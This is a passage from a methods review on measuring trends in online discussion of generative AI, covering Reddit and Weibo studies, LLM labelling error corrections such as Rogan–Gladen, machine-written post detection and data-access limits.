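| Emotional share of posts | 2% | 7.5% |

One emotional conversation in a thousand leads to a post in both years. For other conversations, the rate falls from one in a thousand to one in four thousand. The total number of posts hardly changes, so a chart of the forum's volume wouldn't show this drop. The example is plausible because the number of people using ChatGPT grew enormously while the number of posts on r/ChatGPT didn't keep pace with the forum's membership.

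Usage records are the best way to tell whether emotional use grew. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for *How People Use ChatGPT*, a different paper with the same main title. Between December 2022 and February 2026, the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves, instead of asking for information or delegating a task, grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. It also grew within individual users, so the rise doesn't come only from new kinds of people joining. This category is much broader than companionship, which helps explain why its share is so much larger than 1.9%.

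Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, found a similar trend in 138,000 conversations from 300 people in the United States and Europe. Over time, more of these people treated ChatGPT as a companion, and those conversations grew longer. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), using public WildChat conversations, also found self-expression more visible in 2025.

None of these samples represents all users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited people who do paid online tasks, and Karnam and colleagues accepted only users with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. But the samples make it unlikely that the rise on Reddit is only a change in what people choose to post.

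Karnam and colleagues report that mental health topics were 19% more common in conversations with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5. But people mostly used GPT-3.5 earlier, so the difference may reflect the model, changes over time, or both.

Emotional use can be important even if it makes up a small share of messages. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite earlier research showing that it is concentrated among a small group of users. Losing a familiar model could be serious for those users, even if most people barely noticed the change.

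### More companions, fewer love stories

Two other studies of Reddit seem at first to contradict the rise on r/ChatGPT. Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, studied posts from 2017 to 2025 by people who described their own romantic or sexual relationships with AI. They started with 1.38 million posts from 60 subreddits. A series of filters, the last of which required a first-person phrase such as "my AI partner" close to a term for an AI companion, reduced these to 3,383. BERTopic sorted them into 29 clusters, one of which made no sense to the researchers, who dropped it. They arranged the remaining 3,292 posts in five groups:

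| Group | Share of posts | Change in odds per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical issues | 31.0% | × 1.19 |
| Platform rules and moderation | 25.7% | × 1.36 |
| Risky or unwanted behaviour by the bot | 20.2% | × 0.59 |
| Users' behaviour and personal consequences | 17.0% | × 1.20 |
| Affectionate, explicitly positive relationships | 6.1% | × 0.70 |

The odds are the number of posts in a group divided by the number outside it. If the odds are multiplied by 0.70 each year, a group with 20% of posts one year would have about 15% the next. Discussion moved away from love and towards filters, updates and bugs.

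This doesn't mean people were less in love. Everyone in the sample had described a relationship with an AI, and BERTopic gave each post only one topic. One user wrote of having "a wife on Replika", a companion app, and complained that she repeated herself and forgot things. The researchers quote this post as an example of technical issues, although it ends with a declaration of love.

Changes in the mix of forums may also explain part of the shift. Five subreddits about Replika and a similar service, Character.AI, supplied 93.6% of the posts. In 2017 the only subreddit in the data was r/replika, and others joined later. If affectionate posts always made up 15% of posts in the Replika forums and 2% in the Character.AI forums, their overall share would still fall from 15% to 5.9% as the Replika forums shrank from 100% to 30% of the sample. The regression included only the year, so it couldn't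 detect this.

In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where most members' partners run on ChatGPT. They fitted BERTopic to 41,867 posts and comments and compared trends before and after the release of GPT-5. The share of texts about platform updates had been almost flat, but after the release it grew by about 0.09 percentage points a day, or more than five points in two months. Sharing of creative prompts and images fell sharply. The tone had been slowly improving, but after the release it slowly worsened.

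The sampling weakens this before-and-after comparison. Reddit limits each request to 1,000 posts, so between October and December 2025 Lee and colleagues collected the most popular posts and the newest ones, then added others by the same users. Everyday posts in the sample therefore probably come mostly from the final months, while earlier months depend more on posts that had been popular. If popular posts contain more pictures and everyday posts more complaints about updates, the same shift would appear even if the community had not changed. Comparing only the popular posts from before and after August would show how much of the shift remains.

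Even so, the three studies are compatible, because they divide by different totals. Dai and colleagues measured companionship as a share of everything on a general forum, while Chang and colleagues measured affection as a share of posts by people who already had an AI partner. With invented numbers, both trends can appear in the same set of posts:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| All posts on the forum | 10,000 | 10,000 |
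| Posts about AI companions | 100 (1%) | 400 (4%) |
| Mainly affectionate | 30 (30% of companion posts) | 60 (15% of companion posts) |
| Mainly about bugs, rules or other problems | 70 | 340 |

The r/ChatGPT data partly fit a pattern in which companionship quadruples as a share of the forum, affection halves as a share of companion posts, and the number of affectionate posts doubles. Posts labelled only with companionship were more than twice as likely as the average post to mention a recent drop in quality, so people were already complaining about the product when they wrote about their companions.

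## Labelled posts about generative AI in China

In the study of r/ChatGPT, a neural network found the features and a language model then labelled every post. Other researchers write a codebook that defines each category before labelling begins. They have a language model apply it to every post and compare a sample of its labels with human labels. A category such as "education" then has the same definition every month, so they don't have to align topics between time windows.

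Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a measurement tool*, present GABRIEL, software that asks a language model the same question about each text and collects the answers in a spreadsheet. They estimate that rating 100,000 sermons on ten attributes costs between $43 and $1,083, compared with about $700,000 for people paid $15 an hour. They found the model's labels generally indistinguishable from human ones on more than 1,000 tasks that people had already labelled. Two of the three researchers did the work at OpenAI, whose models they tested.

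Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, got a less reassuring result because they tested the conclusions researchers draw from labels. They had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, usually by missing a real difference. Newer models made fewer mistakes, but the risk of a wrong conclusion depended more on how close a result was to the threshold of statistical significance than on how well the model labelled.

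These findings are compatible because labels that are right nine times in ten can still distort a comparison if the mistakes are more common in one group or month than in another.

### From 595,403 posts to twelve topics

In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) combined a survey of 934 people, 68 interviews and an analysis of posts on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform. They used the survey to measure trust and the posts to show which consequences of generative AI people discussed in public, and how favourably.

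The researchers searched Weibo with 18 terms for posts from 1 January 2023 to 1 September 2024, and had 595,403 left after removing duplicates. They then narrowed these down in three steps:

1. Two people labelled 700 posts as relevant or irrelevant. A post was relevant if it discussed what AI does to social groups, institutions or everyday life, which excluded most product announcements, tutorials and marketing. The researchers later expanded the set to 2,200 posts, partly by choosing ones that their classifier was unsure about.
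2. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on these labels. It picked out 203,657 posts.
3. A larger model, deepseek-v4-flash, labelled each of those posts using a codebook with 12 topics and a thirteenth category for posts at the boundary of the subject. A post could have several topics but only one primary topic. The model also labelled its stance as negative, neutral or positive.

Of the labelled posts, 152,485 had a primary topic among the twelve, and 151,083 of these also had a stance. Work and productivity was the largest topic, with 37% of posts, followed by visions of a future with AI (15%), creative work (14%), misinformation and deepfakes (13%), and education and AI literacy (11%).

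### Accuracy, F1 and kappa

The scores that Lai and colleagues report for the relevance classifier imply these counts for the 280 posts they used to test it:

| | Classifier: relevant | Classifier: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| People: relevant | 66 | 17 |
| People: irrelevant | 27 | 170 |

Accuracy is the fraction of labels that match, here 236 of 280, or 84%. That sounds good, but a classifier that rejected every post would reach 70%, because most posts are irrelevant. F1 avoids this problem by combining precision and recall, and ignoring the correct rejections:

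F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is 66/93 = 0.71 and recall is 66/83 = 0.80, so F1 is 0.75. The classifier missed about a fifth of the relevant posts. More than a quarter of the posts it kept were irrelevant, but the larger model could remove them in the next step.

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

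If the people and the classifier had each assigned their labels at random, in the same numbers as before, they would have agreed on 57% of posts. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore (0.843 − 0.568)/(1 − 0.568) = 0.64. The two people who labelled the first 700 posts had a kappa of 0.69 with each other, so the classifier came close to human agreement on a task that people found fairly hard.

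To check the larger model, Lai and colleagues compared its labels with human labels for 200 posts. The model matched the human label for primary topic on 88% of the posts (kappa 0.869) and for stance on 80% (kappa 0.716).

The kappa for topics is close to the accuracy because chance agreement was only about 8%. A sample spread evenly over the twelve topics would give about that figure, but work and productivity alone makes up 37% of the corpus. If the model labels posts about work less accurately than other posts, its accuracy on the whole corpus is below 88%.

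Lai and colleagues calculated the trends from all of a post's topics, not just its primary one, so the scores for identifying all the topics matter more for the trends than the 88% for the primary topic. On this harder task, F1 was 0.750 when they pooled the decisions for all topics and 0.771 when they averaged the topics' separate scores. These scores are respectable but leave more room for error.

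The stance labels may partly reflect a post's topic. Asirvatham and colleagues warn that a model can guess a label from something that usually accompanies it. In the Weibo corpus, 83% of posts about misinformation and deepfakes had a negative label. Most of these posts probably were negative, but the model may also have marked neutral reports as negative because deepfakes are an unpleasant subject. If so, a change of stance within a topic would be hard to detect.

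### Holding the search terms constant

A search for "deepfake" finds different posts from a search for a chatbot's name. If more of the corpus comes from one search term, topic shares can change even if each term still finds the same kinds of posts. This happened in late August 2024, when a surge of posts about deepfakes changed the mix of search terms for that month.

Lai and colleagues adjusted for the mix by estimating each topic's share as if every month had the same proportions of posts from each search term. In this invented example, a chatbot's name and "deepfake" are the only two terms:

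| | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Posts found with the chatbot's name | 900 | 500 |
| Of these, about misinformation | 10% | 10% |
| Posts found with "deepfake" | 100 | 500 |
| Of these, about misinformation | 80% | 80% |
| Raw share of misinformation | 17% | 45% |
| Adjusted share | 31% | 31% |

Over both months, 70% of the posts were collected with the chatbot's name and 30% with "deepfake". Using those proportions in each month gives an adjusted share of 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 80% = 31%.

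The better line to use depends on the question. The adjusted line shows whether a topic became more common among posts found with the same search term, but it can't correct for a fall in a term's recall. If people really did write five times as many posts about deepfakes, the raw rise to 45% is a real change in what they discussed, and the adjustment removes it.

These are the adjusted changes between January 2023 and August 2024, with 95% confidence intervals for stance:

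| | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Work and productivity | −8.32 |
| Education and AI literacy | +6.56 |
| Emotional interaction | +3.97 |
| Negative stance | +0.32 (−1.82 to 2.47) |
| Positive stance | +1.49 (−0.79 to 3.77) |

The three topic trends remained when Lai and colleagues allowed for posts being similar on days up to a month apart, but a small rise in misinformation and deepfakes did not. They also refitted the models without August 2024, without its last three days, without the posts found by searching for "deepfake", and without everything after June. The apparent rise in concern about fairness depended heavily on the last weeks of data.

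Lai and colleagues held the mix of topics and search terms constant when they measured stance, so their result is that posts on the same topic became neither clearly more negative nor clearly more positive. Someone scrolling through Weibo could still have seen more negative posts about AI than before, because the mix of topics could have changed. For example, if the share of posts about deepfakes, 83% of which are negative, grew by ten percentage points at the expense of posts that are 30% negative, the overall share of negative posts would grow by 5.3 points, but the adjusted stance wouldn't change.

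### A doubling that looks like a small rise

Labelling errors distort trends even when they stay constant. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the fraction of posts outside a category that the model correctly leaves out. Together they determine the share that a chart will show:

measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Take a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and a topic that doubles:

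| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 2% | 4% |
| Posts correctly given the label | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Posts wrongly given the label | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Measured share | 6.5% | 8.0% |

The chart shows a rise of less than a quarter instead of a doubling. In the earlier month, three out of four posts with the label don't belong to the topic, because 98% of posts are about something else and a specificity of 95% means that 5% of those still get the label.

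Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, where they estimate the share of Pinterest views that go to content that breaks the platform's rules. If the true share is 0.1% and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, the measured share is almost twice the true one. They therefore write their prompts mainly to avoid false positives, and have experts review sudden increases before accepting them as real.

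If the error rates are known, the distortion is easy to undo. Solving the equation for the true share, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two authors of a 1978 article on medical screening tests:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the earlier month, the formula gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, which is correct. It can also give a negative share if the measured share is smaller than the false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, and sets negative results to zero.

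The correction does harm if the error rates change and the analyst assumes they haven't. Suppose the topic stays at 2% of posts but specificity falls from 95% to 93%, perhaps because people start using the topic's vocabulary in other contexts. The measured share then rises from 6.5% to 8.5%, more than it did when the topic really doubled. Correcting the later month with the old specificity gives 4.6%, so the topic appears to more than double when its share hasn't changed.

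*Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of programs that classify the mood of posts fell by up to 23.4% around major events. Companies also update their language models, so Dobi and colleagues use a fixed version where they can and have people review a random sample of each day's content.

The way people label posts can also change over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three native speakers of Setswana labelled 3,565 tweets in eight batches. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.98 for tweets they labelled within a minute of one another, but 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Some of the near-perfect agreement may come from annotators talking to each other as they worked. Even so, having people label January's posts in January and June's in June would be unwise.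 It would be better for them to label posts from all months in random order, without seeing the dates.

Checking every month takes many labels. With 200 random posts labelled from a month, a corrected share of 2% has a margin of error of about four percentage points from uncertainty about specificity alone. Counting the posts on the topic among those 200 gives a margin of about two points, so for a rare topic the human labels can be more useful on their own than as a correction. Baumann and colleagues similarly found that with 100 human labels and no model, researchers wrongly reported a difference about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Corrections reduced these false positives but made researchers miss many more real differences.

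*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) recommends trying human labels first. It calls the usual practice of reporting precision and recall without correcting for misclassification a "transparency ritual".

Constant labelling errors probably don't explain the Weibo trends, because they would normally make the trends look smaller. If the model labelled emotional interaction with the error rates in the example, the true rise would be about 5.3 points instead of the measured 3.97. Changing errors could explain the whole rise only if the false positive rate grew by about four points in twenty months. That seems unlikely for a model applying one codebook, but people checked only 200 posts, an average of ten a month, which is too few to rule it out.

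### Tools and trust on Reddit

*Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* used an open-ended search to build its categories. The researchers fitted LDA with 25 topics to 122,506 posts from 80 subreddits for creative work, from April 2022 to February 2025. They kept 18 topics and merged them into six themes, then read 150 conversations from each theme, 900 in total, and revised the themes while reading. They moved advice on writing prompts into a larger category for learning to use tools, and made helping one another a separate category, which had been hard to see in the LDA topics. Claude Sonnet 3.5 then sorted all the conversations into the eight resulting categories.

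Learning to use tools accounted for more than half of the discussion. The share was 59% in forums devoted to particular tools and 43% in general art forums, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on the choice of forums. Posts about what AI can and can't do rose from 17 in October 2022 to 285 in December, after ChatGPT's release.

Claude's labels matched the human ones 81% of the time, but accuracy varied by category. For posts about what AI can and can't do, precision was 93% and recall 64%, so the model would count only about 69% (0.64/0.93) of the actual number of posts. An error of that size can't explain a jump from 17 to 285, but it could easily hide or create a change of a few points.

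The accuracy also depended on automated comments, falling from 81% to 56% when the researchers left them out. Some forums have a program that replies to AI-generated images by asking for the prompt, and the model can identify these posts from that reply. If moderators add or remove such a program, or reword its message, the labels may change even if people write the same posts as before. Comparing accuracy before and after such changes would measure their effect.

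*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) measured attitudes rather than topics. The Drexel University research group collected about 230,000 posts from 39 subreddits, dated from November 2022 to June 2025, and used GPT-5.1 to label each one as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither. Drexel's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, which announced the study's journal publication in 2026, reported 31% trust, 26% distrust, 41% neither and 1% both. Trust was slightly more common than distrust for most of the period, and distrust peaked around OpenAI's developer conference in late 2023.

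People found these labels hard to assign. Five annotators read each of 2,690 posts, and their agreement, measured with a kappa for more than two annotators, was only 0.42. Pessianzadeh and colleagues dropped the posts on which no three annotators agreed, about a sixth of the total. They therefore tested GPT-5.1 on the easier posts but used it to label the full corpus, which also includes difficult ones.

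The test sample was also unusual because only 17% of its posts expressed neither trust nor distrust. The researchers wanted plenty of examples of each, so they used two other language models to select the posts. GPT-5.1 did well on posts that expressed distrust (F1 0.89) or trust (0.84) but poorly on those that expressed neither (0.60), labelling 27 of roughly 74 as trust or distrust. Posts that express neither are far more common in the full corpus, so this mistake has a much larger effect there.

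Applying the logic of the Rogan–Gladen correction to all three main labels at once gives a rough idea of its size:

| | Published share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41% | 59% |
| Trust | 31% | 23% |
| Distrust | 26% | 18% |

After the correction, trust is still the more common of the two attitudes, but well over half of the posts express neither. The correction may be too large, because the neutral posts in the test sample may have been harder to recognise than most neutral posts. If so, the true figures are closer to the published ones. Having people label a few hundred posts drawn at random from the whole corpus would settle the question.

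Pessianzadeh and colleagues also did not adjust the monthly trends for the mix of forums, even though some forums, such as r/LocalLLaMA and r/deepseek, opened only in 2023. They divided each month's labels by all of that month's posts.

It is also debatable whether the posts express trust. The writer of one of the study's examples loves having ChatGPT explain technical matters as if to a medieval noble, but may still check everything important elsewhere. Lai and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring trust only in their survey and describing the Weibo posts only as favourable, neutral or unfavourable.

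### Subjects without a category

*Temporal Narrative Monitoring in Dynamic Information Environments* (2026) notes that classification works efficiently when categories are well defined and stable, but reveals little about how a discussion changes. Fast and Horvitz accepted the same limit when they listed their hopes and concerns about AI in advance. The limit is harder to notice when a language model does the labelling, because it can nearly always assign a post to a category that roughly fits. Posts about a new kind of AI companion might be labelled "emotional interaction" and raise that category's share, and the chart wouldn't show that they cover a different subject from the earlier posts.

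Lai and colleagues reduced this risk by revising their codebook as they read sampled posts, and the AI literacy researchers did so by starting with LDA. Both eventually had to stop adding categories. An analyst who keeps collecting posts after that can track the share that the model puts in no substantive category. On Weibo, about 51,000 of the 203,657 candidate posts, a quarter, fell outside the twelve topics. If that share grows, fitting a topic model to the leftover posts may reveal what is missing. The analyst can then add a category and relabel the whole corpus, so that the new category's trend covers the early months too.

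Fixed definitions make the months within a study comparable, but they don't make different studies comparable. The 31% of Reddit posts labelled as trust and the share of favourable posts on Weibo measure different attitudes, so they can't show whether Chinese or English-speaking users think better of AI. A language model could cheaply apply one codebook to both platforms. People would have to check the labels separately in each language, because if the model's specificity differed by a few percentage points between languages, that could look like a difference in attitudes between the two groups of users.

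## Machine-written posts and closing platforms

A trend can be wrong even if every post has the correct topic label. Software may have written some of the posts, and others may have disappeared before anyone collected them.

### Looking for machine-written comments on Reddit

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, searched for machine-written text in 51 large subreddits from January 2022 to December 2024. They used Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable a text is. At each position, a language model calculates the probability of every word that could come next. The detector then compares the writer's words with those the model would choose on average:

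score = (log-probability of the actual words − average log-probability of the model's choices) / standard deviation

Suppose that after "AI will take my" the model gives "job" a probability of 0.7, "place" 0.2 and "soul" 0.1. The average log-probability, weighted by these probabilities, is about −0.8. "Job" has a log-probability of −0.4, so it adds 0.4 to the top of the fraction, while "soul", at −2.3, subtracts 1.5. People use unlikely words more often than language models do, so human writing tends to score lower.

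The program converts the score into a probability that a machine wrote the text. La Cava and colleagues counted a text as machine-written only if this probability was at least 0.99. They also ignored texts shorter than 250 tokens (words or parts of words) because detectors are less reliable on short texts. This left 9.0 million of 38.1 million comments.

| Type of community | Share of comments analysed | Share of flagged comments | Flagging rate relative to average | Highest monthly rate in one subreddit |
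|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 18% | 30% | 1.6 | 6.3% (r/askscience, July 2023) |
| Social support | 50% | 27% | 0.5 | 7.7% (r/malefashionadvice, July 2023) |
| Discussion | 16% | 21% | 1.3 | 1.3% (r/politics, September 2023) |
| Identity | 7% | 18% | 2.6 | 8.5% (r/teenagers, February 2023) |
| Chit-chat | 9% | 5% | 0.6 | 3.1% (r/funny, May 2023) |

The overall rate of flagged comments is low despite the high peaks. The detector flagged no more than 1.3% of comments in any discussion subreddit in any month, and it flagged discussion comments at an above-average rate, so it must have flagged less than 1% of all comments.

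The paper describes machine-written text as more common in technical and social-support communities and least common in discussion communities. But in its own counts, the detector flagged discussion comments more than twice as often as social-support comments. The description may come from comparing subreddits one by one, which gives a brief spike in a small forum as much weight as a low, steady rate in r/politics.

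La Cava and colleagues saw the first rise in November 2022, the strongest concentration in the following months, and another increase in early 2024. They link these changes to the release of ChatGPT and later models. But ChatGPT came out on 30 November, so it can't explain any rise earlier that month. The two peaks of July 2023 came just after a protest in which many subreddits restricted posting. If fewer people were commenting, the machine-written share could have risen without any increase in machine-written comments.

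### What the detector misses

La Cava and colleagues report no error rates for Reddit comments whose authors are known. The months before ChatGPT provide a partial check, because almost everything flagged as machine-written then should be a mistake. Only r/teenagers stood out in those months. The researchers found posts there with no punctuation and a lot of repetition, and they attribute the early signals to primitive text generators. It seems at least as likely that teenagers were pasting the same phrase repeatedly, since a language model easily predicts a phrase that has just appeared several times.

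A similar mistake may explain the highest rate among posts that start a thread, 7.5% in r/socialism in the last quarter of 2022. ChatGPT was available for about a third of that quarter, so if it wrote all the flagged posts, it would have written more than a fifth of the forum's long posts in its first month.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested the same detector. They took 300 real posts from before ChatGPT and had four language models write a matching post and a matching reply for each. They measured how often the detector scored a machine-written text higher than a human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For posts, the result was between 0.88 and 0.97. For replies, it was 0.79 with GPT-4o but only 0.55 to 0.66 with the other three models.

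These comments could be as short as 200 characters, so the detector should do better on the longer comments in La Cava and colleagues' study. Even so, as people switch to models that the detector recognises less well, the measured share of AI-written comments can stay flat or fall while the true share grows. The stable rate after 2023 is therefore weak evidence that people stopped adopting AI for their comments.

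The finding that about 2% of users wrote all the machine-written comments is also less informative than it seems, because a user is counted in this group as soon as the detector flags one comment. La Cava and colleagues report that between 10% and 40% of these users' comments were machine-written, and they take this as a sign of regular use. But someone with five long comments, one of them wrongly flagged, would fall within that range at 20%.

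### When machine-written posts share a topic

A small number of machine-written posts can change a trend if most of them are about the same subject. In this invented example, people write exactly the same number of posts about AI and jobs in both months:

| | Earlier month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by people | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| Of these, about AI and jobs | 1,960 | 1,960 |
| Machine-written posts | 0 | 2,000 |
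| Of these, about AI and jobs | 0 | 1,500 |
| Measured share of AI and jobs | 2.0% | 3.5% |

Attention to jobs appears to grow by almost three quarters, although machines wrote only 2% of the later posts. A detector that caught 60% of the machine-written posts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would remove part of the error. Deleting everything it flagged would lower the later share of posts about jobs to 2.6%, which would still look like a rise.

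If machines write 2% of posts, as in the example, they can add at most two percentage points to a topic's share of posts. They could therefore account for a rise from 2% to 3.5% but not for one from 10% to 20%. The limit is higher for LDA, which counts words, because machine-written texts tend to be longer. In the discussion communities that La Cava and colleagues studied, comments flagged as machine-written averaged 419 words and the others 253.

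On LinkedIn, machine-written text is more common and does favour certain topics. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026 with a detector called EditLens. Among users with at least two posts, the fifth with the highest AI scores wrote more about labour and employment than the fifth with the lowest (18.9% of their posts against 12.3%) and less about politics (1.6% against 5.9%). They also posted more often. As such users produce more of the site's posts, the share about work would rise and the share about politics would fall, even if nobody's interests changed.

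EditLens classified 23.2% of the recent posts as "AI-generated". But it also classified 6.6% of posts from 2012 to early 2022 that way, and nearly all of those must be mistakes. If that false positive rate still holds, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a true share of about 18% assuming EditLens catches every AI-generated post, or about 23% assuming it catches 80% of them.

Error rates also differ between kinds of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated separate rates for different languages, text lengths and types of website, using pages from before 2022 to measure false positives. It found that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. Its corrected figures for 2019 still ranged from 0.8% to 4.9% across groups of websites, although the true figure must have been close to zero. So even a careful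 correction can be off by a few percentage points, which is more than the entire share of many topics.

Deleting every flagged post would also remove some people's own words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) found that an older detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of other posts. The gap is small, and some of those posts may have been machine-written, but a filter like this could slightly reduce the share of any topic that autistic people write about more. It could also remove posts that people used a chatbot to tidy up, such as a complaint about losing a job, even though the complaint is still their own.

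It is safer to plot each trend with and without the posts flagged as machine-written, and to measure the detector's false positive rate for each topic on posts from before ChatGPT. Many studies do neither. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which tracks how Reddit users react to new AI models, acknowledges that it can't reliably identify machine-written posts in its data.

### A forum where only machines post

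Moltbook is a Reddit-like website on which AI agents write the posts and people can only watch. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself. On 3 March 2026 the site had 2.85 million agents, 1.77 million posts and 12.1 million comments, according to Wieczorek (2026), in *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*

Wieczorek applied BERTopic to 357 posts about science and 2,526 replies and found 60 topics, with fewer than 50 texts each on average. Many of the topics concerned the agents' memory, learning and capacity for self-reflection, often mixed with philosophy or physics. Posts about human culture received less attention.

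These topics can be as coherent as any on Reddit, but they describe the output of language models and the instructions that owners gave their agents. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, software that passes requests to models such as Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Text files set each agent's name, tone and principles, and list tasks for it to check regularly. If posts about consciousness doubled on Moltbook, the cause could be a new model, a change to the standard files or one owner starting a thousand agents. None of these would show that more people were thinking about machine consciousness.

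Moltbook is easy to exclude from a corpus because it is known to be a site for AI agents. The same agents can also post on other websites, where their posts aren't labeled as machine-written.

### Archives that close and posts that disappear

Long series also depend on companies continuing to supply data. Twitter began charging for access in early 2023, and Fortune (2023) put the monthly fees in the tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars. Anthis and colleagues had collected their tweets through Twitter's academic interface, which shut down later in 2023, so their study can't show how discussion there developed once ChatGPT was no longer new.

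Reddit announced its own API charges in April 2023. In June, Fortune's *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023) reported that thousands of forums had gone dark over the new policy. Reddit also cut off Pushshift, an independent archive that many researchers relied on. According to *On TheoryOfReddit*, one of the purported reasons was that Pushshift kept posts after their authors had deleted them and was slow to act on removal requests. Nordic APIs' *Everything You Need To Know About the Reddit API Changes* reported that Reddit was working to restore access for approved moderators, which would not help researchers.

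Researchers can now get historical Reddit data in two main ways. Ibrahim and Zaki used Arctic Shift, a successor to Pushshift with data up to late 2025. Others apply to Reddit for Researchers, an official programme that Reddit built with the non-profit OpenMined. OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* reported dozens of participants. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* used the programme, and its series ends in February 2025 because the available data ended then.

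According to a copy of Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy*, academic researchers may keep data only as long as a project strictly needs it. They must also rerun their queries on the latest export so that their findings reflect deletions. This protects people who regret a post, but the corpus changes every time a researcher collects it, so nobody can repeat a study on exactly the same texts.

Deletion can create a trend by itself, because older posts have had more time to disappear. Suppose that people write 200 posts about AI companions and 800 about other subjects every month. They delete 3% of the remaining companion posts each month, perhaps out of embarrassment, but only 0.5% of the others. A researcher who collects everything at once would find:

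| | Posts from two years ago | Posts from this month |
|---|---|---|
| Companion posts still available | 96 | 200 |
| Other posts still available | 709 | 800 |
| Measured share of companion posts | 12% | 20% |

The r/ChatGPT study left out deleted posts, which could have inflated the rise it found in posts about therapy. Deletions are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 0.7% to 3.0%, because therapy posts from January 2023 would have to be less than a quarter as likely to survive as other posts from that month. Researchers who have to rerun their queries anyway can measure the effect by comparing each topic's count for the same month in two successive exports.

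### Forums that were already changing

People also move between forums, which can look like the effect of an event in a before-and-after comparison. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 advice subreddits, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby subreddits that chatbots could not replace as easily. After ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice subreddits grew by about 5% relative to the hobby subreddits, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

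Six subreddits for casual questions, such as r/explainlikeimfive, lost 18% of their posts relative to the hobby subreddits, but this is not good evidence that people took their questions to ChatGPT instead. Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, and also found an average loss of about 18% a year.

This test would also suit topic trends. If a topic's trend seems to bend when a new AI model comes out, the analyst can pretend the release happened in each earlier month and see how often a bend of the same size appears. These results serve as a null model if the series begins well before the release.

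Other changes on Reddit can have similar effects. During the protest in the summer of 2023, the ratio of posts in the advice subreddits to posts in the hobby subreddits rose to about 40% above its usual level, then fell back. In a slightly larger set of hobby subreddits, the share of sampled posts with at least 200 characters of text rose from 21% in 2021–22 to 42% in 2024–25. A study that drops shorter posts would therefore keep twice as large a share of hobby posts in the later period, and hobby topics would seem to grow.

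Moves between platforms are harder to correct for. If people who worry about AI leave X for a rival site, the level of worry measured on X will fall even if each of them worries as much as before. Following the same accounts over time shows who has left but not what they now write elsewhere.

### Who writes about AI

Most Reddit users write under pseudonyms, and a corpus of their posts doesn't record their age, sex or country. Researchers can therefore rarely weight the posts to match the population, as pollsters do with respondents. Figures on who uses a platform wouldn't solve this, because many users read without posting, and only some of those who post write about AI. According to *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, people who post about AI are probably more technically engaged than most chatbot users and more likely to be early adopters.

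The choice of forum can also affect how divided people seem. University of Rochester's *Who is more polarized about AI* describes an analysis of nearly 34,000 Reddit comments in which the tech community was more divided about AI than the "general public", meaning people who comment in less technical subreddits. A changing mix of forums could therefore make opinion seem to polarise.

A survey starts from a defined population instead. For a British survey on AI described by Communications of the ACM, researchers drew 3,513 adults from a randomly recruited panel and weighted the answers to represent the population. This let them compare groups, and they found that Black and Asian people were much more concerned about some uses, such as facial recognition in policing. Few people knew about one influential use of AI. Researchers can't measure this lack of awareness from posts, because people don't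 write about things they have never heard of.

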